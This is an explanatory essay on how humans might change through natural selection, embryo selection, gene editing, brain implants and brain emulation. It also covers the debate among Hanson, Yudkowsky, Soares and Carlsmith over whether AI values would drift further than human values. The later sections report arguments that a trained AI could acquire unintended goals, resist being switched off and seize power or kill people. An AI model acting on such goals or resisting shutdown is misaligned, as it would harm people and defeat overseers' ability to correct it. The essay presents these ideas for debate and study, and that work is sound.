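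Seven hundred years is very quick for evolution. But the calculation holds only if the strength and direction of selection, the heritability, and people's surroundings all stay the same. If they stayed the same for 10,000 years, people would be a metre taller.

### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, measured natural selection over the past 18,000 years. The team, led from David Reich's group at Harvard, analysed DNA from the remains of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during that time, and from 6,438 modern people.

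The researchers first had to distinguish selection from migration. When farmers move into a region, their gene variants become more common there, whether or not the variants help anyone survive. They therefore used how genetically similar the individuals were to one another to predict how common each variant should have been in each person's population. They then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. If a variant became steadily more or less common in a way that ancestry couldn't explain, it was probably under selection.

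Previous surveys of ancient DNA had found at most 21 places in the genome where selection had acted. Akbari and colleagues found 479 where they put the probability of selection above 99%. A variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost 0% to about 20% in 4,000 years. Most of the others spread more slowly. In the team's model, selection of the median strength they found multiplies a variant's odds by about 4.4 every 10,000 years. A variant that began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would reach about 33%, or odds of roughly 1 to 2, in that time.

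The team also examined traits that depend on many genes. For each of 563 traits, they calculated a score by adding up the variants that raise it in people today, giving more weight to those with larger effects. Forty-four of the scores had changed significantly according to all three of their statistical tests. Over ten thousand years, the score for light skin rose by 1.8 standard deviations, the score for body fat fell by 1.0, and the score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.7. The score for height showed no significant trend after they allowed for ancestry, though it had seemed to show an enormous one before.

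These are standard deviations of the score, which usually accounts for only part of the variation in a trait. If a score accounts for a tenth of the variation, a shift of one standard deviation in the score predicts a shift of about a third of a standard deviation in the trait.

Several geneticists think the study claims too much. In Carl Zimmer's (2026) report for the New York Times, Sasha Gusev of Harvard Medical School doubted the statistical methods and said the findings "still require a leap of faith". Akbari and colleagues had projected that selection acted on at least 3,800 variants in all. Graham Coop of the University of California, Davis, thought many of these might have spread for other reasons. Iain Mathieson, who led an earlier study in Reich's laboratory, was more convinced by the 479 variants than by the claims about traits.

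Variants that raise the odds of smoking today have been getting rarer for 10,000 years, but Europeans have had tobacco for only about 460, so for most of that time selection must have been acting on something else. Few people had any schooling for most of the period either, and the variants associated with more schooling today overlap heavily with those associated with less body fat and a lower risk of diabetes. Selection may have favoured a metabolism suited to farming, with the effect on schooling as a by-product.

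The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, adds that a score calculated from living people may not be valid for ancient ones. Geneticists often track a variant that sits near the one that matters, and the two may not have been inherited together in an earlier population. Akbari and colleagues found the same trend for schooling when they used effects measured in East Asians, so mistakes about European ancestry are unlikely to explain it. But this doesn't show how the variants affected a Bronze Age herder. The evidence falls well short of showing that Europeans evolved to be cleverer.

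There is much less evidence for other parts of the world. In the preprint *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five regions and found 31 signals of selection, 24 of them in Europe. They found none in Africa or South Asia, but they attribute the differences between regions to how much selection their data allowed them to detect. They think researchers studying Europe find such different totals mainly because each team sets its own significance threshold.

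Hawks believes that human evolution has been unusually fast for the past 40,000 years. Populations grew more than a hundredfold, which produced many more mutations, and farming brought new foods and diseases. Selection favoured the ability to digest milk as an adult only in societies that depended on dairy animals. People can't simply decide to stop evolving, but the direction of their evolution has depended a good deal on how they chose to live. This is a problem for the claim that humanity will change "whatever anyone does".

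Selection can also reverse. A variant of the immune gene TYK2 that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis rose to about 9% of the population between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3%. If selection had been constant for tens of thousands of years, many variants would now be universal in some populations and absent from others, but geneticists know of only a handful. Akbari and colleagues use a method that assumes constant selection, though they accept that it can't have been constant. The breeder's equation may therefore be accurate for a few generations but very wrong over the next ten thousand years.

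### Lineages that barely change

Darwin expected that no living species would reach the distant future unchanged, but some lineages have come fairly close. Klotz notes that horseshoe crabs have changed little in form over more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Nautiloids, the group of shelled sea animals that includes the modern nautilus, go back about 500 million years.

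This comparison is unfair to humans because it sets whole groups against one species. The horseshoe crabs of 450 million years ago belonged to different genera from those alive today, and mammals as a group are also far older than humans. Fossils can also mislead, since a crab's shell may stay the same while its chemistry and behaviour change. Even so, these animals show that a body plan can outlast any future people can sensibly plan for.

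One reason for this is that natural selection often works against extremes and so keeps the average where it is, which biologists call stabilising selection. Birth weight is the standard example, because very small and very large babies have been less likely to survive. Colbran and colleagues found strong evidence of stabilising selection on women's waist-to-hip ratio across the populations they studied, and they suggest that competing demands of reproduction are responsible.

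The human genome is still changing. Akbari and colleagues estimate that only about 2% of the changes in the frequency of genetic variants came from selection in a consistent direction. Chance and fluctuating selection account for the rest. Many of these changes make little or no difference to anyone's body or mind, so a species can keep changing genetically and still look and act much as it did.

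It would be even harder for *Homo sapiens* to split naturally into several species. This usually requires populations to stay apart for a very long time, and people now travel and have children together all over the world.

### Dying out before changing

A species can evolve only if it survives long enough. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated how likely natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are to drive humans extinct before then. They based the estimate on how long humans have already survived, because any list of possible disasters might leave something out.

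If the yearly rate of natural extinction is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago, the same reasoning suggests the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000.

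Only survivors can make this calculation, so they may mistake luck for safety. To address this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that a species must pass some further step, such as inventing language or science, before it can study its own past. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that reached this step would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short history, but ours is long. In their simplest model, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however long the step usually takes.

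The reasoning fails if science can only arise after a very long and nearly fixed time. They find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over human history, which excludes nuclear war and engineered diseases. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one such war in a thousand would kill everyone, even his lower figure gives that year an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000, more than four times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit on the natural rate.

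So humanity will probably not die out from natural causes before it has had time to change. Some change is certain, because the mix of gene variants differs in every generation. Over the next ten thousand years, the averages of some traits will probably shift, but if the last ten thousand years are a guide, most people will still fall within today's range and some of the shifts will later reverse. Nobody yet knows how often humans lose a trait permanently, as they did on schedule in the imagined chain of generations. Judging by other hominins, a new species would probably take hundreds of thousands of years to replace ours, if it ever did. For people to become unrecognisable within a few centuries, something much faster than natural selection would have to change them.

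## How technology could alter people or create successors

Several technologies could change people much faster than natural selection does. Parents can already choose among embryos by their genes, and surgeons have put electrodes into people's brains. Editing embryos, copying brains and building artificial minds could change far more. People could use some of these technologies to change themselves or their children, while others could create successors that take over from people, who may not change at all before they lose control or die out.

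### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often gives a couple several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score for a trait such as height. Akbari and colleagues calculated the same kind of score from ancient DNA. The couple can then ask for the embryo with the highest score. Nobody alters the DNA, and the child is one the couple could have had anyway.

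The expected gain over an average embryo from the same couple is

G = E(max of n) × √(R²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos, R² is the share of the trait's population variance that the score predicts, and G is in population standard deviations. The formula halves R² because scores have half as much variance among siblings as among strangers. The square root turns this variance into a standard deviation. On average, the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies E(max of n) standard deviations above the mean.

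For ten embryos, E(max of n) is 1.54. If the score predicts 10% of the variance, G = 1.54 × √0.05, or about 0.34. That is roughly 5 IQ points or 2.4 cm of height. In the earlier example, natural selection took between eight and nine generations to change average height by the same amount.

But embryo selection affects only the children whose parents use it. IVF accounted for about 2.6% of American births in 2023. If all those parents had chosen among ten embryos in this way, the average for that year's babies would have risen by less than 0.01 standard deviations.

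Having more embryos helps surprisingly little. With 1,000 embryos, E(max of n) is about 3.24, only twice the figure for ten. More accurate scores help more, though R² must quadruple to double the gain.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated how much parents could increase a child's height or IQ by choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score. Scores at the time predicted about a quarter of the variance in height and a twentieth of the variance in IQ. With five embryos, a typical number, the expected gain was about 2.5 cm or 2.5 IQ points. The researchers also examined 28 large families with grown children. In most, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

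Karavani and colleagues then considered a future score that predicted 15% of the variance in IQ. A child of average parents, chosen from ten embryos, would have an expected IQ of about 106, but the actual figure could easily be between 88 and 125. The child would still have about a one in four chance of an IQ below the population average.

Scores have improved since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Researchers compare siblings because unrelated people with similar genes often live in similar circumstances, so a score can pick up the effects of wealth or schooling. Those effects don't help in choosing between embryos with the same parents.

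Within families, the new score had a standardised effect of 0.355 on a reasoning test. Squaring that gives an R² of about 0.13, which the formula converts to a gain of 5.8 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. However, the test has only 13 questions, so luck and mood affect the results. Correcting for this raises R² to about 0.21 and the gain to about 7.4 points.

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* had put the maximum gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 6 points. The new result is below that ceiling before the correction and above it afterwards, so part of the disagreement is about how to measure intelligence. The correction is standard, and parents presumably care more about a child's ability than about one short test. But the company that owns the score has kept secret how it was built, so outsiders can't check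 how well it predicts. Among American children, the score's effect was also about a third smaller for African Americans than for those of European descent.

Advertising has made the gains from embryo selection look bigger. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) quotes the founder of Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, claiming that its model "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The 14 points are the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Few parents would have picked the lowest-scoring embryo without the test, and the gain over an average embryo is about 7 points, according to the company's own paper. The US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify which embryo will be smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

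Nucleus claims more success with height. It says its score explains 43% of the variance within families, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). With that figure as R², the formula would give a gain of about 5 cm from choosing among ten embryos.

One patient paid about $10,000 for the company's screening, though she mainly hoped for a healthy child, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. A rival company, Herasight, also screens for height, longevity and IQ (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) considers even screening for the risk of common diseases unproven and not ready for clinical use. According to Live Science (2026), there is also no agreement on how accurate a score must be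 before parents rely on it.

Even with a perfect score, a child would only have a mixture of the parents' variants. Repeated selection could go much further. If scientists could turn an embryo's cells into eggs and sperm, they could breed several generations in a laboratory, choosing the best embryos each time, before any child was born. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but doing the same with human cells has proved harder. In 2025 a team in Oregon made 82 human eggs using the nuclei of skin cells. About 9% of them developed into early embryos after fertilisation, and these had abnormal chromosomes.

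### Editing embryos

Gene editing can introduce variants that neither parent has. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a short strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts it. The cell often disables the gene when it repairs the cut, but researchers can also supply a template for a new sequence. Newer tools called base editors can change a single DNA letter without cutting through both strands.

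In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used a base editor to treat a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a dangerous liver disorder. They aimed to change only his liver cells, so his children shouldn't inherit the edit. Germline editing, by contrast, changes an embryo, egg or sperm, and the change can pass to every later generation.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, twin girls. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. His data suggested that at least one twin was a mosaic, with different edits in different cells. This happens when the editing enzyme keeps working after the embryo has begun to divide. Mosaicism makes edited embryos hard to check, because the few cells a laboratory removes to test may not match the rest.

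The enzyme can also cut in the wrong place, and even a correct cut can do harm. In 2020 Michael Zuccaro and colleagues at Columbia University reported that about half the cuts they made at one site in human embryos went unrepaired. Some embryos lost a large part of the chromosome, or all of it.

Few of the traits that interest transhumanists depend on a single gene. Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 2025 that editing relatively few variants could, in theory, greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease or diabetes. They expected such editing to become feasible within three decades. But scientists often don't know which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect, and many variants have more than one effect. The variant of TYK2 that raises the risk of tuberculosis, for example, also protects against several autoimmune diseases.

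Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo prohibited it, and that none expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. Even so, in 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million from investors to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and Manhattan Genomics started up in New York with similar aims. Both companies said they wanted to prevent serious disease.

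A child with a few edited genes would still be human by most definitions of a species. After many generations of heavy editing, the descendants might not be human, especially if they could have children only with one another.

### Brain implants

Implants can change people who are already alive. Electrodes in or near the brain record the activity of neurons, and a computer learns which patterns accompany an attempt to move or speak. Elon Musk's company Neuralink inserts fine threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Paralysed people have used the implant to move a cursor and play computer games.

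Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people were taking part in its trials, up from 12 the previous September. Across the whole field, Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted only 67 people who had taken part in trials of implanted brain–computer interfaces by the end of 2023. Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described an implant that turned a man's attempts to speak into text with up to 97.5% accuracy, after motor neurone disease had made his speech very hard to understand.

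That implant helped a man recover an ability he had lost, but it is much less clear what an implant could add to a healthy brain. A thousand electrodes can record from only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Some of the threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of place within weeks. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, however much information their senses take in. If the limit comes from thinking rather than from moving the fingers or mouth, a direct connection to a computer may not make anyone much faster.

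An implant leaves the brain in place, so the person's memories and character normally stay too. Surgeons can usually remove the device, but removal doesn't always undo the change. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to regard it as part of herself. When its maker ran out of money, it was removed against her wishes.

### Copying brains

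Whole-brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Anyone who accepts Moravec's view that a person is a pattern could regard the copy as the same person. Researchers currently map a brain's wiring, or connectome, by preserving a dead brain, cutting it into extremely thin slices, photographing these with an electron microscope and tracing every neuron from one slice to the next. Researchers would then need to model how signals travel through the connectome.

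The first complete map of a nervous system, published in 1986, showed the 302 neurons of a small roundworm. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. The next year, another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. Scientists have mapped only fragments of mammal brains in comparable detail, including a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about half a billion connections.

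A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a female fly's. Researchers at Harvard and Google needed 1.4 million gigabytes to store images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex. An entire brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so storing images of it at the same resolution would take about 1.7 trillion gigabytes.

More storage won't be enough, because a wiring map doesn't directly show how strong each connection is, how it changes with learning, or how surrounding chemicals affect it. Researchers have had the roundworm's map for forty years, but nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. Even so, in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple model from the fly's wiring that correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to the taste of sugar and help the fly to feed.

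If emulation ever works for humans, it could preserve more of a particular person, including their memories, habits and attachments, than any other route to an artificial successor. It would not preserve the body, and anyone scanned by today's methods would have to be dead first. A faulty copy might be confused or in pain, and the person who chose to be scanned would not be alive to say whether they regretted it.

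### Artificial minds

Developers can build an artificial mind without understanding the brain. A large language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it enormous amounts of text and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions of the next word. Developers then train it further to give answers that people, or other models, rate highly.

Most of what a language model starts with comes from people. It picks up their languages, science, jokes and prejudices, and a lot of advice about how to live. But it has no childhood, parents or human body, and it doesn't inherit the drives that evolution gave animals, such as hunger. People can run thousands of copies of it at once, and pause or delete any of them. A model trained on many people's diaries doesn't continue any of their lives. It may have learned what they wrote about their children, but the children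 aren't its own. These differences don't settle whether a model feels anything.

Some AI training relies much less on human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and Go, and learned to play both better than any human by playing against itself. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a language model to reason by rewarding it mainly for correct answers. The model's written reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages, so the company added readable examples when training the next version. Sutton, who welcomes succession by AI, expects future AIs to learn mostly from their own experience. If he is right, these successors may have less in common with us than today's models do.

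Forecasts of when machines will match people vary by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The respondents' combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and an even chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For a question about automating every occupation, the combined answers gave an even chance by 2116. The heads of several leading AI companies, however, have predicted systems that match people at most intellectual work within a few years.

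### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed | Can it be undone? | Who consents? | What continues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | One human generation per round | Not for the child, but later parents can choose differently | The parents | Ordinary descent, with the parents' own gene variants |
| Embryo editing | One human generation per round, with larger changes possible | Not for the child, and descendants may inherit mistakes | The parents | Descent, perhaps with new gene variants |
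| Brain implants | Years, within one person's life | Often, by surgery | Usually the patient | The same living person |
| Brain emulation | Unknown, but copying would be fast once it worked | No, if scanning requires the person's death | The person scanned, but not the copy | Memories and character, without the body |
| Artificial minds | Months or years between versions | Only while people can still shut them down | Mostly the developers | Human culture, without descent or anyone's memories |

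People can use embryo selection, gene editing and implants to change themselves or their children. Those who object can decline, though this may become difficult if everyone else's children have an advantage at school or work. The genetic routes are also slow. If embryo selection shifted a trait by 0.34 standard deviations per generation, even families that used it in every generation would need about 84 years to move the trait's average by one standard deviation. People would have time to notice a mistake, and later parents could stop.

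Artificial minds could take over without changing anyone's genes or brain, so refusing every enhancement would not protect a person. This could happen within the lifetimes of people alive today, well before natural selection had noticeably changed the species. We therefore can't infer from the certainty of slow biological change whether artificial minds will replace us.

Brain emulation could count as either altering people or creating successors. Someone who freely chose to have their brain scanned would be changing themselves, if the copy was the same person. But if a few thousand people did this and their copies multiplied until they ran the economy, then for everyone who hadn't been scanned, successors would have taken over, even if the copies still remembered being human.

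## Whether human values would drift as far as those of machines

A copied brain would at least start out with human values, but many people fear other artificial minds because they expect them to want something very different from what we want. Robin Hanson replies that our own distant descendants will also want something very different. In his view, human values have changed enormously without anyone choosing the change and will keep changing with or without AI, so the fear of artificial minds is mostly fear of the future. If he is right, human values are part of the pattern that is bound to change, and machines pose no special threat to them.

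### Hanson's parity argument

Hanson has made this argument in many posts and debates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
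2. In fact, AIs are no more likely than future humans to do or have any of these things.
3. So the greater fear of AIs is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Hanson defends premise 2 in two ways. He expects AIs to be more like us than the pessimists think, because companies will design them to fill roles that people fill now. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Panickssery, 2023) gives extracts from Hanson's Quillette article, where he argues that makers and customers roughly choose the values an AI acts on, and test those values by trying the AI in unusual situations.

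He also expects future humans to be less like us than most people assume. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he lists changes he has seen in his lifetime. Parents now give children far more attention, religion and patriotism have declined, and people accept homosexuality much more readily. He finds it shocking that "no one seems to be in charge" of these changes.

The AI researcher Katja Grace questioned Hanson about this in a debate that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. She suggested that people's core values, such as experiencing happiness, hardly change, and that people mostly change how they serve them. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and he doubted that anyone could say which values are core. You might not mind people forgetting a song if they still like hip hop, or forgetting hip hop if they still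 like music, or even giving up music if they enjoy something equally complex and skilful. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop. How far values have changed therefore depends partly on how broadly we describe them.

Hanson has since complicated his own case. In *Fear Change* (2025), he writes that for thousands of years people's techniques changed much more than the values they served. Values have changed quickly only in the last few centuries, and he thinks we should be very afraid of that. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* outlines a 2024 talk in which he explained why. There are now fewer separate cultures, and famine and war destroy fewer of them, so a culture can pick up harmful habits without a healthier rival replacing it.

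This worry is about whether cultures will survive, and a culture could survive with values we would hate. But the worry also shows a gap in the parity argument. If changed humans and changed machines are equally dangerous, we could either fear machines less or fear changes in ourselves more.

### Why a trained mind might want strange things

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers train an AI rather than design what it wants, and that training rewards behaviour in the situations that come up during training. Evolution shaped us in a similar way. Our ancestors developed a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy, and we then invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost none. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for would have had trouble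 predicting that. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training, and pursue it in a form nobody had imagined.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an AI like this would kill us if it became powerful enough, even if it didn't hate us. Almost any goal takes energy and materials, which people also use, and people might try to switch the AI off or build a rival. They also don't expect the AI's own life to make up for the loss. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, quotes their view that a machine could feel joy, but only "if we carefully crafted it to have that ability".

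Yudkowsky had already made a broader claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that almost nothing of worth would remain in a future whose goals didn't inherit human morals in reliable detail. For example, a mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might seek the feeling of discovery without discovering anything. He wrote that "a single blow and all value shatters", though he added that not every blow would do this. *Complexity of value* compares such losses to misdialing a phone number. If you get nine of the ten digits right, you don't reach someone who is 90% like your friend.

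Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings who looked nothing like us and had pleasures he couldn't understand, as long as their values had grown out of ours. It is therefore wrong to call his view a prejudice against machine minds.

In a later essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith suggests that the best argument that a small difference in values matters so much is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. Among ordinary schools, those with better exam results may well teach better. But if you searched every possible school for the one with the highest results, you might find one that drilled its pupils in past papers all day and taught them nothing else. Similarly, an AI with slightly wrong values might do much good in ordinary circumstances, but something terrible once it could choose among all possible futures.

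Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a proof, and he mentions Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special. Removing boredom altogether is a large change, and it doesn't follow that a mind slightly more tolerant of repetition would ruin everything. The argument also depends on something pursuing the wrong values with enormous power and little resistance.

### Whether the argument condemns all descendants

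Hanson replied that the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book "prove way too much". He divides future creatures into a small group, "us", and a much larger one, "them". Training or selection will have changed them, so we can't predict what they will want, and they will be far more powerful than we are. By the book's reasoning, they will kill us. Hanson argues that the same could be true of any large group of human descendants, so we would have to prevent all of them from existing, or at least from changing.

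He also doubts three of the book's claims. He thinks happiness is probably common among minds, and that knowing how a mind was trained helps us predict what it will want. He doubts that people have only one chance, at the start, to get an AI's values right. They might spend a long time watching what it does and rewarding the behaviour they like.

Readers took up the second point in the comments on Hanson's post. Falk Lieder argued that our taste for sucralose was predictable, because evolution gave us a crude detector for sugar that is easy to fool. Erich Grunewald replied that this hardly explains chess, poetry or monasticism. Both may be right, in which case we can expect a trained mind to want some things its makers didn't intend, but we can't list them. Another comment quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs, which people have bred for friendliness by controlling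 which ones reproduce. The comparison offers some comfort about AIs that people can still correct, but less about AIs cleverer than people, because breeders have always been cleverer than their dogs.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on where future minds start as well as on the fact that those minds will change. Hanson's reply would succeed if they relied only on the change. Unless engineers intervene, our descendants will start with human brains and spend years depending on adults, as children do now. A language model learns from human writing, but its structure differs from a brain's and it isn't raised as a child is. Hanson answers that culture makes people nearly as pliable as AIs, and he suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA. Much of their disagreement depends on how far culture can change people who share the same kind of brain.

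The argument from fragility is more vulnerable to Hanson's objection. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition, or with happy experiences that had no connection to reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, they might produce a worthless future if they had unlimited power. Two people who agree about nearly every practical question can want opposite things when given extreme power. Suppose one wants to maximise happiness and the other only wants to minimise suffering. Both would give a child with toothache a painkiller, but with power over the whole universe, the first might fill it with bliss and the second might empty it of life. If tiny differences in values are fatal, each of us could trust only people exactly like ourselves, and perhaps not even our future selves, because our values may change.

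Carlsmith presents this as a warning about the argument, not as Yudkowsky's opinion. People with different values live together partly because nobody has absolute power over everyone else. That suggests we should worry about how much power a mind has as well as what it wants.

### Takeover and steering

Carlsmith has two replies to the parity argument. The first is that violent takeover differs from gradual change. If values shift over many generations, nobody has to die early, whereas an AI that seized power could kill everyone alive. It isn't prejudice to fear someone because they are likely to kill you. Hanson expects law and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people, but Carlsmith thinks he takes too much for granted. Courts can protect weak people from strong ones because someone even stronger will enforce the ruling. If AIs held most of the power, it isn't clear who would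 enforce the law against them.

Two readers who commented on Carlsmith's essays support Hanson. One observes that clever people could band together against everyone else but don't, because they have little else in common, and AIs may not unite against humans either. The other points out that population growth also fills the world with people who don't quite share our values, yet few of us would be better off if there were 800 million people instead of eight billion. These are good reasons not to treat every new mind as an enemy, but they are less reassuring if the new minds don't need us. Clever people need farmers and nurses, and most people added to the population have something to gain from trading with the rest.

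Carlsmith's second reply is that Hanson's conclusion doesn't follow even if his facts are right. If human values would drift, even without AI, until our descendants created a world that we would find worthless, then anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to steer it more, and no reason to stop caring about what AIs do.

Hanson objects that steering isn't feasible or fair. In Lantz's paraphrase, he compares it to people in 1960 deciding what every future computer could be like. Parents try to raise children who resemble them, but let the children choose some things. Carlsmith shares some of this discomfort and wants to leave room for moral progress, so for him steering doesn't mean fixing today's opinions for ever. He also denies that steering amounts to brainwashing, because people who can affect which of two possible minds will exist, and choose the kinder one, haven't tampered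 with anybody's mind.

### How much values have changed

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their beliefs and priorities since 1981. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who led it for many years, had already begun similar surveys in western Europe. In 1970, about four times as many people there prioritized order and stable prices as prioritized free speech and a say in government. By 2000, the two groups were about the same size. Each age group had largely kept its priorities as it grew older, so most of the change came from young people replacing old ones.

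Some attitudes have changed even more. In Gallup's polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. But in 2024, Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed World Values Survey data from 76 countries and found that countries' values had grown further apart since 1981, especially on tolerance and self-expression. Rich Western countries had moved away from much of the rest of the world. Hanson thinks national cultures are merging, particularly among elites. That may be true of elites, but these surveys cover whole populations.

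Surveys can make opinions look firmer than they are. *Our values are underdefined changeable and manipulable* describes a 1950 poll in which 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States. The share rose to 73% when pollsters asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union first. Survey researchers reduce this problem by asking the same questions in the same way each time, but even Gallup's figures on marriage between black and white people cover little more than two human generations.

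Anthropologists can take a longer view by comparing societies that have been apart for thousands of years. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. They found 962 moral judgements of such behaviour, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly, because it showed he wasn't afraid of the owner. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used a computer to search accounts of another 196 societies for words connected with rules to behave in these seven ways, and found most of the rules in most of the societies.

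Researchers who look for seven broad rules tend to notice agreement and miss differences in how people apply those rules. A slave-owning society can praise fairness and helping one's group while excluding slaves from both. So the surveys and the anthropological records are compatible, because people have changed their minds quickly about obedience, sex and religion while keeping some very general rules.

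This evidence counts against Hanson's suggestion to Grace that human values could change without limit. It is less useful for distinguishing humans from machines. Curry and colleagues think the rules are common because they help people cooperate. If so, AIs that had to cooperate might learn similar rules, but they might apply them only to one another.

### A model of drift

Suppose each generation keeps 98% of the previous generation's values and replaces the other 2%. After 35 generations, 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, of the original values would be left. With 28 years to a generation, half our values would be gone in just under a thousand years, although no parents would have noticed much difference between their children and themselves.

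The 2% figure is invented, and the model can't be right over very long periods. Farming began more than 10,000 years ago, or about 357 generations. At this rate, less than a thousandth of the first farmers' values would be left, and societies separated for that long should share almost none. Either values usually change much more slowly or some are far more durable than others. Some may also return, as Hanson believes several hunter-gatherer values have.

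| Assumption | Share of values after 35 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation keeps 98% | 49% | 13% |
| 40% of values never change, and each generation keeps 98% of the rest | 70% | 48% |
| Each generation keeps 98%, and 1% of lost values return | 56% | 37% |

The share falls towards zero in the first case, never drops below 40% in the second, and settles at one third in the last. A forecast for the distant future therefore depends less on how fast values are changing now than on whether anything holds some of them in place. In humans, inherited needs and feelings might do so. An artificial mind would have something similar only if its makers built it in or the mind learned it in training.

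The table also treats every value as equally important, which Yudkowsky would dispute. Suppose losing any one of five particular values would ruin the future. If each has an independent 98% chance of lasting through each generation, the chance that all five survive 35 generations is 0.49⁵, or about 3%. Nearly half of all values would remain, but they probably wouldn't include all five of the essential ones. If he is right that value is fragile, unchecked human drift could be almost as bad as he expects AI to be, unless those five values are unusually durable.

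### Years or generations

If developers released a new AI every six months, and each version also kept 98% of the last one's values, half the original values would be gone after 35 versions, or 17 and a half years. If each version kept 90%, losing half would take a little over three years.

Hanson doesn't see why he should care about clock time rather than the number of events the creatures involved live through. This seems right for judging a world in the far future, because if our descendants end up cruel, it matters little whether that took a thousand years or twenty.

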